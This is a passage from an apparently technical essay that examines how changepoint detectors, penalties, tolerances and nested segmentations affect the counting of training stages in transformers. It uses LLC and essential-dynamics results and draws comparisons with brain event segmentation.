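Raising the penalty *P* is a poor remedy. The number of segments is inversely proportional to the cube root of *P*, so multiplying *P* by eight only cuts the 11 segments to about half. Getting down to one segment takes a *P* of 5,000, about 470 times the original 10.6. At that setting, the detector would also miss a real sudden jump in the middle of the 200 checkpoints unless the jump were larger than 0.5, half the height of the ramp, whereas with the original *P* it could find a jump of about 0.023.

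Straight lines have the opposite weakness. If the lines have to join up, a signal that jumps cleanly from one level to another needs a short, steep segment in between, so it is split into three segments instead of two. A smooth arch of height 1, with the same noise, penalty and number of checkpoints, takes about five unconnected straight lines, while the plateau rule would find only one boundary, at the top.

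These examples apply directly to LLC curves, which mostly rise and fall smoothly. Two detectors given the same LLC estimates and a reasonable penalty may find different numbers of stages because one assumes constant levels and the other assumes slopes. In that case, a higher stage count is not evidence of greater sensitivity to changes in the network.

### A test for settings alone

If settings alone explain why two detectors disagree, there should be some pair of settings, one for each detector, at which they find the same number of boundaries and place corresponding boundaries within a stated distance of each other. Matching the number alone is easy, unless no setting of one detector produces that number. Extreme settings must be excluded, because any two detectors agree if both find no boundaries or both put one at every checkpoint.

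The regression network already passes the easy half at the published tolerance, with four LLC boundaries and four forms. But the last form is at step 168,900 and the last boundary is at step 320,000. Loosening the tolerance doubles the number of boundaries, so the counts no longer match, but one could still hope that some of the new boundaries fall on the forms:

| Form | Nearest published boundary | Distance | Nearest added boundary | Distance |
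|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 34,500 | 40,000 | 5,500 | 23,000 | 11,500 |
| 106,100 | 126,000 | 19,900 | 80,000 | 26,100 |
| 168,900 | 126,000 | 42,900 | 220,000 | 51,100 |

None of the added boundaries is closer to a form than a published boundary was. On a logarithmic time axis, step 220,000 is slightly closer to the last form than step 126,000 is, but it is still about ten checkpoints away. All four added boundaries also lie outside the periods when the path circles a form.

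Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless say that essential dynamics corroborates some of the additional substages, because the forms fall inside them, as in the substage from step 126,000 to step 220,000. Earlier in the same paper, they count a form as support for a boundary if it occurs near the end of a stage. A form in the middle of a substage doesn't meet that standard. It may show that something was happening during the substage, but not that the looser tolerance put the substage's boundaries in the right place.

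This is moderately good evidence against the idea that the tolerance alone explains why the LLC and essential dynamics divide this run differently. It is weaker evidence against the idea that settings in general explain the difference. Hoogland and colleagues tried only one looser tolerance and did not also vary the settings of essential dynamics, such as the smoothing width or the judgment of what counts as a vertex. They also did not look for forms in LR5, so a boundary at the start of that stage cannot be compared fairly. The detailed comparison covers only one training run.

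The curvature of the loss, by contrast, has a turn near step 20,000 that matches no published boundary but is only 3,000 steps from the near-plateau at 23,000. The looser tolerance therefore adds a boundary in about the right place. But there are still only two turns and eight boundaries, so the settings explain at most part of this disagreement.

In the language model, sign changes alone put boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the forms are at steps 7,000 and 17,700. Both detectors find three stages, but their second boundaries are 9,200 steps apart. The published tolerance adds a boundary at step 17,000, close to the later form, and another at step 900, with no form nearby. No tolerance can remove the boundary at step 8,500, because it is a sign change.

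The LLC falls by only 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so more smoothing might turn that dip into a pause in a long rise. The two boundaries would then merge into a single near-plateau, perhaps close to the form at step 7,000. Nobody appears to have tried this, so settings could still explain the language model's result, though the relevant setting would be the smoothing, not the tolerance.

### Changepoints in Pythia and in grammatical tests

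Recent studies apply changepoint algorithms to training runs with far fewer checkpoints than the LLC curves have. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) used PELT on two models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The signal measures how abruptly information about a sentence becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict a property such as grammaticality, fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies across layers, and used the curve's steepness as the signal. The 19 checkpoints ran from step 0 to step 143,000, and most were early in training.

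PELT found one changepoint in the model with 410 million parameters, at step 256, and none in the model with 1.4 billion. In the smaller model, average steepness rose from 39.57 before the changepoint to 66.02 after it. Rahbar suggests that the larger model reorganizes in a more complex way.

The apparent increase of 67% after the changepoint may come almost entirely from one bad fit. The values at the ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards average 66.02, but the one at step 1,000 is near 300, and Rahbar calls it a likely artefact of the curve fitting. The other nine average about 40, which is practically the same as before the changepoint.

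In the larger model, the steepness stays between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000, then falls to near zero by step 4,000. This resembles the temporary bump described above, where the count jumps straight from one segment to three. A lower penalty might have produced two changepoints in the larger model, giving it more stages than the smaller one. The description of the analysis doesn't give the penalty value, so readers can't tell how close the larger model came to that result.

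It does give a minimum segment length of three checkpoints. The last three checkpoints, at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000, therefore have to stay in one segment, so PELT couldn't place a boundary after step 32,000. This rules out boundaries in more than three-quarters of the training steps and is part of the reason these models show no late stages.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* ran two detectors on essentially the same signal, the perplexity gap, for each of 67 classes of grammatical rule. One detector, labelled CUSUM, picks the checkpoint where the average gap before it differs most from the average gap after it. The other uses the ruptures software library with a cost function that responds to any change in the distribution of values, and reports the first changepoint it finds.

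For the classes that the study tabulates, both detectors give one boundary and so two stages. The places often differ widely:

| Grammatical class or group | CUSUM | ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Passives with animate subjects | 1,250 | 4,900 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, first set | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Average of the nine classes learned late | 20,367 | 6,994 |

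In the last row, the averages are more than 13,000 steps apart in a run of 30,800. The matching counts are weak evidence of agreement, because the CUSUM rule always returns one boundary, at the checkpoint with the largest difference, and even pure noise has such a checkpoint.

The way this rule compares averages may explain some of its extreme results. An average over two or three checkpoints is much noisier than an average over twenty. In a series of 40 checkpoints, the noise in the difference is more than twice as large two checkpoints from an end as it is in the middle, so the largest difference will often appear near an end by chance. Many versions of the method correct for this by giving less weight to unbalanced splits, but the study's formula only leaves out a small fraction of checkpoints at the edges. The boundary at step 30,000 for causative verbs is consistent with this bias.

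### Choosing a number of hidden states

Another approach, the hidden Markov model, replaces boundaries with states. It treats the network as being in one of *k* hidden states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own typical signal values and a fixed probability of moving to each of the others. Hu and colleagues (2023) and the PolyPythias study of repeated Pythia runs (2025) used such models and chose *k* with an information criterion.

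The choice of criterion then takes the place of *P*. For a single signal with normally distributed noise, a model with *k* states has *k*² + 2*k* − 1 parameters, so going from three states to four adds nine. With 200 checkpoints, the BIC penalty for those nine parameters is about 48. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), another standard choice, adds 2 per parameter, for a penalty of 18. If a fourth state improves the fit by 30 on the same scale, the BIC gives three states and the AIC gives four.

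A run can also have more stages than states, because it can return to an earlier state. For example, it may have three states and five stages. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the number of states in one study with the number of boundaries in another, even if both had used the same criterion.

### Thresholds from control runs

Most of these settings come from a formula or from someone's judgment. A threshold can also be set by measuring how much a signal varies when nothing of interest happens. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, did this for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The encoders learned without labels, but because the images were synthetic, Kakati knew the shape and energy values behind each one and could measure how well a simple readout recovered them. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readout's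 performance fell abruptly and never returned to its peak.

Kakati then applied three standard changepoint methods to signals that need no labels, such as the loss. Kakati set the threshold for each signal and method at 1.1 times the largest value the method's statistic reached in control runs, which used images with a different distribution of shapes and showed no such decline. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the decline.

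The best combinations caught only 9 of 26 declines in time, even though Kakati picked these combinations after seeing the results. They also raised false alarms. One, based on the estimated number of dimensions that the features occupy, did so in six or seven of the 13 runs without a decline.

Changing the signal made far more difference. One signal, LiDAR, measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the encoder's features. When Kakati built the groups in the same way as the training pairs, two of the changepoint methods caught at most one of the 26 declines. When each group instead contained images with newly drawn shapes, the same two methods caught 23 to 25, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. Kakati calibrated the thresholds in the same way both times.

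This comparison comes close to holding the settings fixed and varying only the signal, unlike the comparisons between the LLC and essential dynamics. It is good evidence that signals can respond to different things, and that careful thresholds can't always make up for the difference. But it comes from small encoders and a single image generator, with four control runs per configuration. Kakati also built the successful version of LiDAR by mistake, and it requires knowing the shape and energy behind each image, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

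## Nested segmentations as a way to reconcile the counts

A detector that finds three stages and one that finds five can both be right if the five stages subdivide the three. This is testable because it predicts that the finer detector will also find every boundary the coarser one finds.

### Refinement with a matching tolerance

Because stages tend to get longer as training goes on, the slack in matching boundaries is better expressed as a ratio of step numbers than as a fixed distance. For a chosen factor *f*, segmentation A refines segmentation B if every boundary *b* of B has its own partner *a* among the boundaries of A, with

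1/*f* ≤ *a*/*b* ≤ *f*.

With *f* = 1.1, for example, {900, 5,200, 20,000} refines {5,000, 21,000}. It doesn't refine {5,000, 5,500}, because 5,200 is close enough to both but can be paired with only one.

If A and B have the same number of boundaries, A refines B only if their boundaries match to within the factor *f*. A hierarchy can therefore explain why two counts differ, but not why two detectors with equal counts put their boundaries in different places.

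If A refines B exactly and B refines C exactly, then A refines C, but with a slack factor of 1.2 the mismatches can build up to 1.44, so A may fail to refine C. A large factor can also match one boundary to two others. Once *f* exceeds about 1.14, some steps between the language model's LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 match both of them.

### Why refinement alone is easy to satisfy

Computer vision has a similar problem, because people asked to divide a photograph into regions choose different levels of detail. One person might outline a face as a single region while another separates the eyes and mouth. In *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) defined an error measure for comparing segmentations with different levels of detail. By this measure, different people's segmentations of the same image were highly consistent.

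At each pixel, the measure takes the segment containing it in each of the two segmentations and calculates the share of each segment that lies outside the other. If one segment lies entirely inside the other, its share is zero and the measure uses that value, so pure refinement adds no error. But two useless segmentations also get a perfect score on any image, one that treats the whole picture as a single segment and one that makes every pixel its own segment.

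In a training run, a detector that puts a boundary at every checkpoint refines every other detector, and every detector refines one that finds no boundaries. Refinement is therefore meaningful only if more boundaries match than would by chance with the same number of boundaries.

### Algorithms that build a hierarchy

**Binary segmentation** takes a signal, a cost function and a stopping rule, such as a penalty for each segment. It makes the cut that improves the fit most, then looks for the best cut inside each piece, and continues until no cut improves the fit by more than the penalty. *Divide and Conquer Dynamic Programming* (2023) describes it as a greedy method that breaks a problem with many changepoints into a sequence of problems with one. The algorithm lists the boundaries in the order it found them. It never removes a cut, so the divisions are nested, and stopping later only subdivides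 the segments it had already found.

Greedy methods are generally faster than exact ones, but the basic version of binary segmentation can be statistically suboptimal, as *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (2026) points out. In the earlier example of a temporary bump, one, two and three segments have squared errors of 64, 53.3 and 0. With a penalty of 20 per segment, the totals are 84, 93.3 and 60, so three segments are best. Binary segmentation stops with a single stage, because its first cut adds 20 to the penalty and reduces the error by only 10.7.

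**Bottom-up merging** works in the opposite direction. It starts with a signal cut into many small segments and repeatedly removes the boundary whose two neighbouring segments differ least, until it reaches a target number of boundaries. The successive divisions are again nested. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) notes that the method can never find a change missing from the initial boundaries, and that its early merges can be unstable because they compare very short segments. In a training run, a bad early merge would remove a boundary from every coarser level.

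**Scale-space filtering** varies the amount of smoothing. Witkin (1983), in *Scale-Space Filtering*, smoothed a signal with Gaussian weights of every width σ and tracked its inflection points, where the slope is steepest or shallowest. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start with heavy smoothing, so that few inflection points remain.
2. Reduce σ gradually. New inflection points appear in pairs, and each pair splits an interval into three.
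3. Follow each inflection point down to the smallest σ to find its location in the original signal, since smoothing shifts it.

The output is a single tree of intervals that covers all levels of smoothing. This works because inflection points never disappear as σ decreases. Yuille and Poggio (1983), in *Scaling Theorems for Zero-Crossings*, proved that the Gaussian is the only filter with this property under natural conditions such as treating every part of the signal alike. They also extended the result to peaks and troughs, which are the sign changes in an LLC curve.

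For the language model, this rules out a count of two stages. With enough Gaussian smoothing, the peak and the trough at either end of the LLC's dip in LM3 would meet and vanish together, so a detector that uses only sign changes would go from three stages straight to one. But the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the published procedure, because fitting a Gaussian process isn't the same as averaging with Gaussian weights. More smoothing could in principle create a new peak or trough.

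Intervals can form a tidy tree without being meaningful. Witkin found that a tree could usually reproduce people's description of what they saw in a curve, but also produced many descriptions that matched nothing they saw. People tended to notice the intervals that persisted over a wide range of σ, so he used this stability to prune the tree.

### The best divisions need not nest

An algorithm that finds the best division for each number of stages separately, as PELT does for a given penalty, has no reason to keep earlier boundaries. Take a noiseless signal that climbs steadily from 0 to 1, and fit a constant level to each segment. If a single boundary lies at a fraction *c* of the run, the mean squared error is

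[ *c*³ + (1 − *c*)³ ] / 12,

which is lowest at *c* = 1/2. With two boundaries, the best places are 1/3 and 2/3, where the error is 1/108, or about 0.0093. Keeping the boundary at 1/2 and adding one at 1/4 gives about 0.0130, which is 41% worse.

| Stages | Best boundaries | Boundaries from binary segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/4, 1/2 (or 1/2, 3/4) |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |

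Two people could run PELT on the same steadily rising LLC curve with different penalties, and one could get two stages and the other three, with no boundary in common. The difference would come entirely from the penalties. So if the stages found by two detectors don't nest, that is only weak evidence that the detectors respond to different changes, unless we know that their algorithms would divide a single signal into nested stages.

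### When nesting counts as evidence

The LLC plateau rule always produces nested divisions when only the tolerance varies, because a looser tolerance keeps every boundary that a stricter one accepts. The regression network's divisions into three, five and nine stages are nested for this reason. Their nesting gives no information about the network, because an LLC curve of pure noise would also produce nested divisions.

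Nesting between separately computed signals is more informative. A form in essential dynamics does not have to lie near a plateau in the LLC, so if forms repeatedly coincide with LLC boundaries, a shared cause becomes more likely. But the two signals are not fully independent. They come from the same checkpoints of the same run, and Hoogland and colleagues located the LLC boundaries first and then looked for forms, partly by eye. Someone who expects a boundary at a given step may more easily see a turn there.

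Hoogland and colleagues repeated the language model's training with five random seeds, which change the initial parameters and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in the LLC curve in every run, and in three of the five runs LM5 divided further. This is consistent with a hierarchy whose coarse level is stable and whose fine level varies between runs, although the LLC estimates are noisiest late in training, where the extra boundary appears.

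### Testing the two transformers

In the language model, the forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700 are at 1.077 and 1.041 times the LLC boundaries of 6,500 and 17,000. With *f* = 1.08, the LLC's five stages therefore refine the three stages from essential dynamics, adding boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500.

To estimate how often this would happen by chance, suppose that each form falls at random between steps 100 and 50,000, uniformly in the logarithm of the step number. This range is ln 500 long, about 6.21. Each of the four LLC boundaries has a matching window of length 2 ln 1.08, about 0.154, so together the windows cover 9.9% of the range. The probability that both forms land in a window is 0.099², about 1 in 100. They must also land in different windows, because two forms can't share a partner, and this lowers the probability to 0.7%.

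Each detector gives four boundaries for the regression network, so one set could refine the other only if the two were essentially the same. With *f* = 1.25, the form at 34,500 matches the boundary at 40,000, and the form at 106,100 matches the one at 126,000. The other two forms match no boundary, so neither division refines the other. The matching windows cover 21% of the range from step 100 to step 500,000. If four forms were placed at random, two or more would land in the windows about 20% of the time, or 15% if they had to match different boundaries.

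These factors were not fixed in advance. They are roughly what it takes to produce the matches, and other choices give different impressions:

| Run | Tolerance | Matched forms | Chance of at least as many matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | factor 1.08 | 2 of 2 | 0.7% |
| Language model | factor 1.25 | 2 of 2 | 5% |
| Regression network | factor 1.08 | 0 of 4 | 100% |
| Regression network | factor 1.25 | 2 of 4 | 15% |
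| Regression network | factor 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 3% |
| Regression network | 20,000 steps | 3 of 4 | 3% |

The last row uses a fixed distance and places the forms at random on a linear time axis. This favours the regression network's earliest form, at step 2,500. That form is only 1,500 steps after the LLC boundary at step 1,000, but 2.5 times as late. Hoogland and colleagues count it as support for that boundary.

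The regression network's two sets of boundaries may well be related, since two of the four tolerances give matches that are fairly unlikely by chance. But a tolerance of a factor of 2.5 pairs the form at 168,900 with the boundary at 320,000, and it is hard to call those the same event. Random placement may also be too weak a baseline, because both detectors put one boundary early and three late. That pattern might reflect how fast the network changes overall rather than any particular change that appears in both signals. The LLC's looser tolerance doesn't produce a hierarchy either, because the boundaries it adds don't fall on the forms.

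Any two segmentations can be drawn as a tree, because they always share a coarse level, even if that level is only the whole run as one stage. Here, the two matches at *f* = 1.25 define a coarse division into three stages, with boundaries near steps 37,000 and 116,000. The LLC adds boundaries at 1,000 and 320,000, while essential dynamics adds them at 2,500 and 168,900. The tree is evidence for a hierarchy only if its coarse level has more boundaries than chance would give it.

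The language model's result is better evidence, but one of its two matches may be partly an artifact of PCA. In an ideal random walk of 50,000 steps, component 3 turns at about step 16,700, which is very close to the LLC boundary at 17,000 and within a factor of 1.07 of the later form, where only component 3 turns. If the later match is a coincidence of this kind, only the form at step 7,000 supports the nesting, and a single random form would match one of the four LLC boundaries about 10% of the time.

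### Nested events in perception and in the brain

Psychologists ask people to watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful event ends and another begins. According to *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing*, viewers can mark both fine and coarse boundaries in the same activity if told which level of detail to attend to. *The neural basis of event segmentation* summarizes several behavioural studies that suggest the coarse boundaries tend to coincide with fine ones.

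The nested button presses seem to support a hierarchy, but they don't establish one, because a single scale of boundary strength could also produce them. *Episodes, events, and models* describes the hypothesis of Newtson and colleagues that some event boundaries are sharp and others fuzzy. If viewers report every boundary they notice when asked for fine events, and only the sharpest when asked for coarse ones, their answers will nest for the same reason that two tolerances on one LLC curve do. Newtson and colleagues also proposed that events form a part-whole hierarchy, which is compatible with this hypothesis.

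Brain recordings allow a test with separate signals. In 2017, Baldassano and colleagues divided the activity of brain regions during a film into periods with a stable pattern, and found that the boundaries overlapped across a set of four regions. *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* (Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues, 2022) extended this to the entire cortex, using recordings of 265 people who watched an eight-minute Hitchcock film. The typical length of a stable period ranged from 4.5 to 27.2 seconds across the cortex, so the number of boundaries differed greatly between regions.

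Raw overlap would favour regions with many boundaries, so they used a relative measure that corrects for this. If *O* is the observed number of shared boundaries, *E* the number expected by chance and *M* the largest number possible, the relative overlap is

(*O* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*).

The overlap is 0 at chance level and 1 if all the boundaries of the region with fewer boundaries also occur in the other. It was significantly greater than chance for 85% of all pairs of locations but stayed below 1, so the regions were only partially nested. To check that shared noise wasn't producing the overlap, Geerligs and colleagues compared boundaries from two independent groups of viewers and got similar results. *Temporal propagation of neural state boundaries in naturalistic context* later described such boundaries as forming a nested hierarchy, a stronger claim than the earlier finding of partial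 nesting.

The measure also works for the two transformers. In the language model, both forms match at *f* = 1.08 and two matches are the most possible, so the relative overlap is 1. In the regression network at *f* = 1.25, chance gives about 0.8 matches with different boundaries, so two matches out of a possible four have a relative overlap of

(2 − 0.8) / (4 − 0.8) ≈ 0.4.

By this measure, the language model is fully nested and the regression network is partially nested, much like the brain regions. But Geerligs and colleagues had hundreds of viewers and many pairs of locations, whereas each transformer provides only one pair of detectors with two or four forms.

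There seems to be no comparable study of training runs. No well-known work from 2025 or 2026 builds a hierarchy of training stages from several signals and tests whether the stages nest more than they would by chance, although somebody may have done this under another name.

### Overlapping changes

In a hierarchy, any two stages are either separate or one is inside the other. Changes in different parts of a network don't have to follow this pattern. Suppose one layer reorganizes from step 10 to step 50 and another from step 30 to step 70. A detector that responds only to the first layer puts boundaries at steps 10 and 50, and one that responds only to the second puts them at steps 30 and 70. Both segmentations are correct, but neither is nested in the other.

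Combining all the boundaries gives {10, 30, 50, 70}, which refines both segmentations and divides the run into five stages. But the period from 30 to 50 is just the time when two processes overlap, not a substage of a larger process. Someone who looked for a distinct change in that period would find the end of one process and the beginning of the other.

The regression network has changes that cross stage boundaries in this way:

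| Change | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Many layer-normalization weights go to zero | between 23,000 and 40,000 | between 220,000 and 320,000 |
| Predictions on unusually large inputs get worse | between 40,000 and 80,000 | between 220,000 and 320,000 |
| The positional encoding, which marks each input's place in the sequence, loses dimensions | during the second part of LR2 | after LR3 has begun |
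| Early examples help the network locate the task | early in LR2 | still improving at the end of the run |

The collapse of layer-normalization weights begins during LR2, continues through LR3 and finishes in LR4. According to Hoogland and colleagues, LR4 differs from LR3 in that the collapse spreads from the network's final normalization layer to earlier ones. A separate timeline for each layer would show this spread directly, while a tree of stages for the whole network has to divide the collapse among several stages.

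Geerligs and colleagues divided each brain location's activity separately, then counted how many locations had a boundary at each moment. Boundaries shared by more locations were generally more likely to coincide with an event that viewers noticed. For a neural network, one could compute a signal for each layer or attention head and count shared boundaries in the same way. A boundary that appears in most layers would be a reasonable candidate for a stage of the whole network. A boundary that appears in only one layer may still mark a real change, but it needn't fit inside the other layers' stages.

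## Checking whether an additional substage is real

An extra boundary can fall within a stage found by another detector without marking a real change. To test a boundary, researchers can repeat the training run, look for something else that changes at the same step, or alter the training and see whether the boundary moves. A real substage can fail any of these checks, so researchers also need to consider what each failure would mean.

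### Repeating the run with other seeds

A boundary that appears in only one of several repeated runs is either noise or an event specific to that run. Repeating the run can't distinguish the two, but either way the boundary is weak evidence of how this kind of network usually learns.

How often a boundary has to recur is less obvious. Suppose a real pause in the LLC is clear enough to pass the tolerance in 80% of runs. It will appear in all of five runs only 33% of the time, so requiring all five would usually reject it. Now suppose there is no real pause, but noise creates one in 20% of runs. The false boundary will appear in at least three of five runs about 6% of the time. If noise creates one in half of runs, that figure rises to 50%.

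The language model's last stage, LM5, split further in three of five seeds. Nobody seems to have estimated how often noise alone would split it. That could happen fairly often, because Hoogland and colleagues ran fewer sampling chains for the additional seeds than for the main run, which makes the LLC estimates noisier.

The evidence across seeds is stronger for the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that LR1 to LR5 appear in the LLC curves of all five seeds, with remarkably little variation. This is good evidence that the four main boundaries are not sampling noise. But they don't mention the near-plateaus at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 in the seed comparison, and nobody has reported applying this check to the proposed substages. It would take little work, since the five LLC curves already exist and the code is public.

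Recurrence also can't rule out an artefact that all the runs share. The five runs appear to have used the same learning-rate schedule, so an effect of the schedule would recur in every one. The boundary at step 220,000 may be such an effect, because the learning rate peaked only 30,000 steps later.

It is also unclear how much the five runs differ. According to one appendix, they have different initial parameters and batches. Another describes models that share an initialization and the inputs in each batch, and differ only in their tasks. The second description may refer to a separate set of models, but if it covers these five, the runs are less independent than they look.

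### Finding another change at the same step

A second check is whether the network's behaviour or internal structure changes at the boundary itself, not just somewhere within the substage. Suppose a weight shrinks steadily from step 100,000 to step 300,000. "Weight shrinks" would describe every substage in that period, but the weight keeps shrinking in the same way across the boundaries between them.

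The language model's boundary at step 900 passes this check well. Hoogland and colleagues set the model's position information to zero at each checkpoint and measured the loss at 13 places in the text, from the first token to the thousandth. Until about step 900, removing the position information made almost no difference to the loss at any of these places. After that, the losses with and without it diverged, so the model had begun to rely on position information.

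The boundary at step 8,500 has similar support. The test measured how strongly each head attends back to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, using 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token appears twice. For the two heads that became induction heads, this score began to rise after the boundary. The model's loss has no clear plateau at either step, so in both cases another signal splits a period of smooth loss and a separate test supports the split.

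Failing this check is weak evidence against a boundary, because researchers may not have measured what changed. Nobody has found a significant change in LM5 or LR5, but a network can change in many ways that no existing metric measures.

### How the network responds to unusual inputs

For the regression network, the most detailed behavioural evidence comes from inputs of unusual size. Hoogland and colleagues multiplied the variance of the inputs by a factor *g* and tracked the error, divided by *g*² to make the results comparable. The network's response changed course several times:

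| Steps | Response to unusual inputs |
|---|---|
| 1,000–4,000 | Predictions shrink rapidly towards zero, for both large and small inputs |
| 4,000–23,000 | Performance recovers for variances up to about 30 times the usual, and barely changes beyond that |
| 23,000–80,000 | Predictions for variances above about 30 times the usual move closer to zero |
| 75,000–130,000 | Predictions on extreme inputs move away from zero, and errors grow for variances above about three times the usual |
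| 320,000–500,000 | Little change |

The changes near steps 23,000, 80,000 and 130,000 all lie within 8% of an LLC boundary or near-plateau. If four changes fell at random between steps 1,000 and 500,000 on a logarithmic axis, at least three would lie this close to a boundary or near-plateau about 2% of the time.

That figure would be more convincing if someone had dated the changes without knowing the LLC boundaries. In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues describe these periods and match them to the proposed substages in the same passage. They also match the change at step 4,000 to the near-plateau at step 7,500, a gap of 3,500 steps.

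### What happened near step 23,000

In-context learning provides a second piece of behavioural evidence for a change at step 23,000. The network's gain between the fourth and eighth examples levelled off at that step, while its gain between the first and fourth kept growing. Hoogland and colleagues describe this as the network no longer getting better at later tokens.

That description can mislead because the scores are differences between errors. Suppose the errors on the fourth and eighth predictions are 1.5 and 0.6, and both later fall by 0.1. The gain between them is still 0.9, although the eighth prediction has improved. On the first prediction, the network has no examples to learn from and was already close to the best possible error, so a growing gain from the first to the fourth means that the fourth was improving. If the gain from the fourth to the eighth stayed flat meanwhile, the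 eighth must have been improving about equally fast. The change near step 23,000 was therefore that the gap between the fourth and eighth errors stopped growing, while the network kept improving on the eighth prediction.

### Dating the collapses

The structural evidence, such as the embedding's collapse, is harder to date. Four of the embedding's five components each account for about 24% of the variance just after the embedding. The fifth accounts for only about 3% at the start of LR2, and roughly half that by the end of training. The 2024 table of substages puts the start of the collapse between steps 7,500 and 23,000. In the 2025 version, the text places it near the end of LR2, and a figure caption places it in the second half of that stage. The second half begins at step 20,500 on a linear axis, but at about step 6,300 on a logarithmic one. The collapse could therefore have started on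 either side of the proposed boundary.

Attention collapsed too, in the sense that some heads settled on fixed positions. Hoogland and colleagues measured this with two scores:

- **Entropy** is 1 if a head spreads its attention evenly over all available positions and 0 if it attends to only one. A head that splits its attention equally between two of eight positions scores 1/3.
- **Variability** is 0 if the head's pattern is the same for every input, and can rise to 1.

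Several heads moved towards zero on both and became recognizable as particular kinds, such as heads that always attend to the previous token. Hoogland and colleagues say that the five main stages line up closely with the entropy curves, but they don't date the individual turns. In the 2024 table, the start of this collapse again falls between 7,500 and 23,000. The kinds of head varied between runs, and some of the other runs developed heads that attend to their own position.

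In the same table, the first layer-normalization weights reach zero between steps 80,000 and 126,000, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers between steps 126,000 and 220,000. These changes are real, and they occurred without any explicit penalty on large weights. But they happen inside the substages, so they don't show that anything changed at step 80,000 or step 220,000.

| Near-plateau in the LLC | Other changes dated nearby | Support |
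|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | None; the nearest is the response to unusual inputs at 4,000 | LLC only |
| 23,000 | In-context gain, response to unusual inputs, and curvature near 20,000 | Best of the four |
| 80,000 | Response to unusual inputs, between 75,000 and 80,000 | Some |
| 220,000 | None | LLC only |

The curvature adds less than the other two at step 23,000, because it describes the same loss landscape as the LLC.

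### Many metrics and few dates

Someone who examines enough metrics will find one that changes near almost any step. Suppose each metric changes course once, at a random point on a logarithmic scale between steps 1,000 and 320,000, and matches a proposed boundary if that change falls within a factor of 1.25 of it. A single metric then has a 7.7% chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is 55% with ten independent metrics and 80% with 20.

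This is a serious problem for the boundary at 80,000, which has one match outside the LLC. Even the three matches at 23,000 are weaker evidence than they seem, because with 20 metrics, three or more would fall near a given boundary by chance about 20% of the time. At least one of four proposed boundaries would get three or more matches by chance more than half the time.

The number of independent metrics is unknown. The entropy score alone gives 16 curves, because the network has eight heads and Hoogland and colleagues scored each one separately for *x* and *y* tokens. Many of these curves probably move together, so the effective number is smaller. But most metrics can change direction more than once.

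A fair test would have to fix its choices before anyone looked at the new data:

1. Use the existing run to choose the tolerance, the smoothing, a short list of metrics and a matching distance.
2. Write down a specific prediction, such as "the gain from the fourth to the eighth example levels off within a factor of 1.25 of the LLC near-plateau around step 23,000".
3. Train the network with new seeds, and let an algorithm date the change in each metric without using the LLC curve.
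4. Repeat the comparison with arbitrary dates in place of the near-plateau, to see how often a match occurs anyway.

Matches in different seeds are not independent. The runs follow similar schedules, so a coincidence at step 23,000 in one run may repeat in the others. A metric may therefore match in at least three of five seeds by chance more often than the roughly 0.4% of the time expected if matches were independent. A better test is whether the metric changes earlier in runs where the near-plateau comes earlier. This test is difficult with the regression network, whose seeds vary so little that researchers would have to change the training enough to shift the timing.

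### Moving or removing a boundary

The strongest check is to intervene on training. If researchers suppress the process thought to produce a boundary, the boundary should disappear, and if they delay the process, the boundary should come later. If the boundary stays where it was, that process probably didn't produce it, though something else may have.

Setting the language model's position information to zero is a more limited intervention, because it shows what a saved network uses but doesn't change the training that produced it. Testing whether learning to use position creates the boundary at step 900 would require training a model that can't use position and checking whether its LLC still pauses.

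Nobody appears to have tested the regression network's substages by intervening on training. One experiment could move the peak of the learning rate from step 250,000 to, say, 150,000, to see whether the boundary at 220,000 moves with it. Another could stop the layer-normalization weights from shrinking after step 40,000. If the near-plateau at 80,000 still appeared, the collapse of these weights would be an unlikely cause. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because freezing weights disturbs the rest of training. A control run that froze a similar number of other weights would help.

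### A turn that moves with the training data

The best example of such an intervention comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, in which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 24 transformers on the same kind of regression problem but varied the number of tasks in the training data. In the earlier regression run, every sequence had a new task *t*. Here, most of the networks repeatedly saw a fixed set of *M* tasks, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768. One network got a new task every time, which corresponds to an infinite *M*. Each task was a list of eight numbers, and each sequence had 16 examples.

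A network with a fixed set of tasks can solve the problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a general method that estimates the task from the examples alone:

*t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY*

The rows of *X* are the earlier inputs, *Y* lists their outputs, *I* is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance, here 0.125. This works for any task, including ones the network has never seen.

The alternative is to memorize the *M* tasks and work out which one fits. The estimate is then a weighted average of the memorized tasks, where each task gets a weight proportional to

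exp( −(sum of its squared errors on the earlier examples) / 2σ² ).

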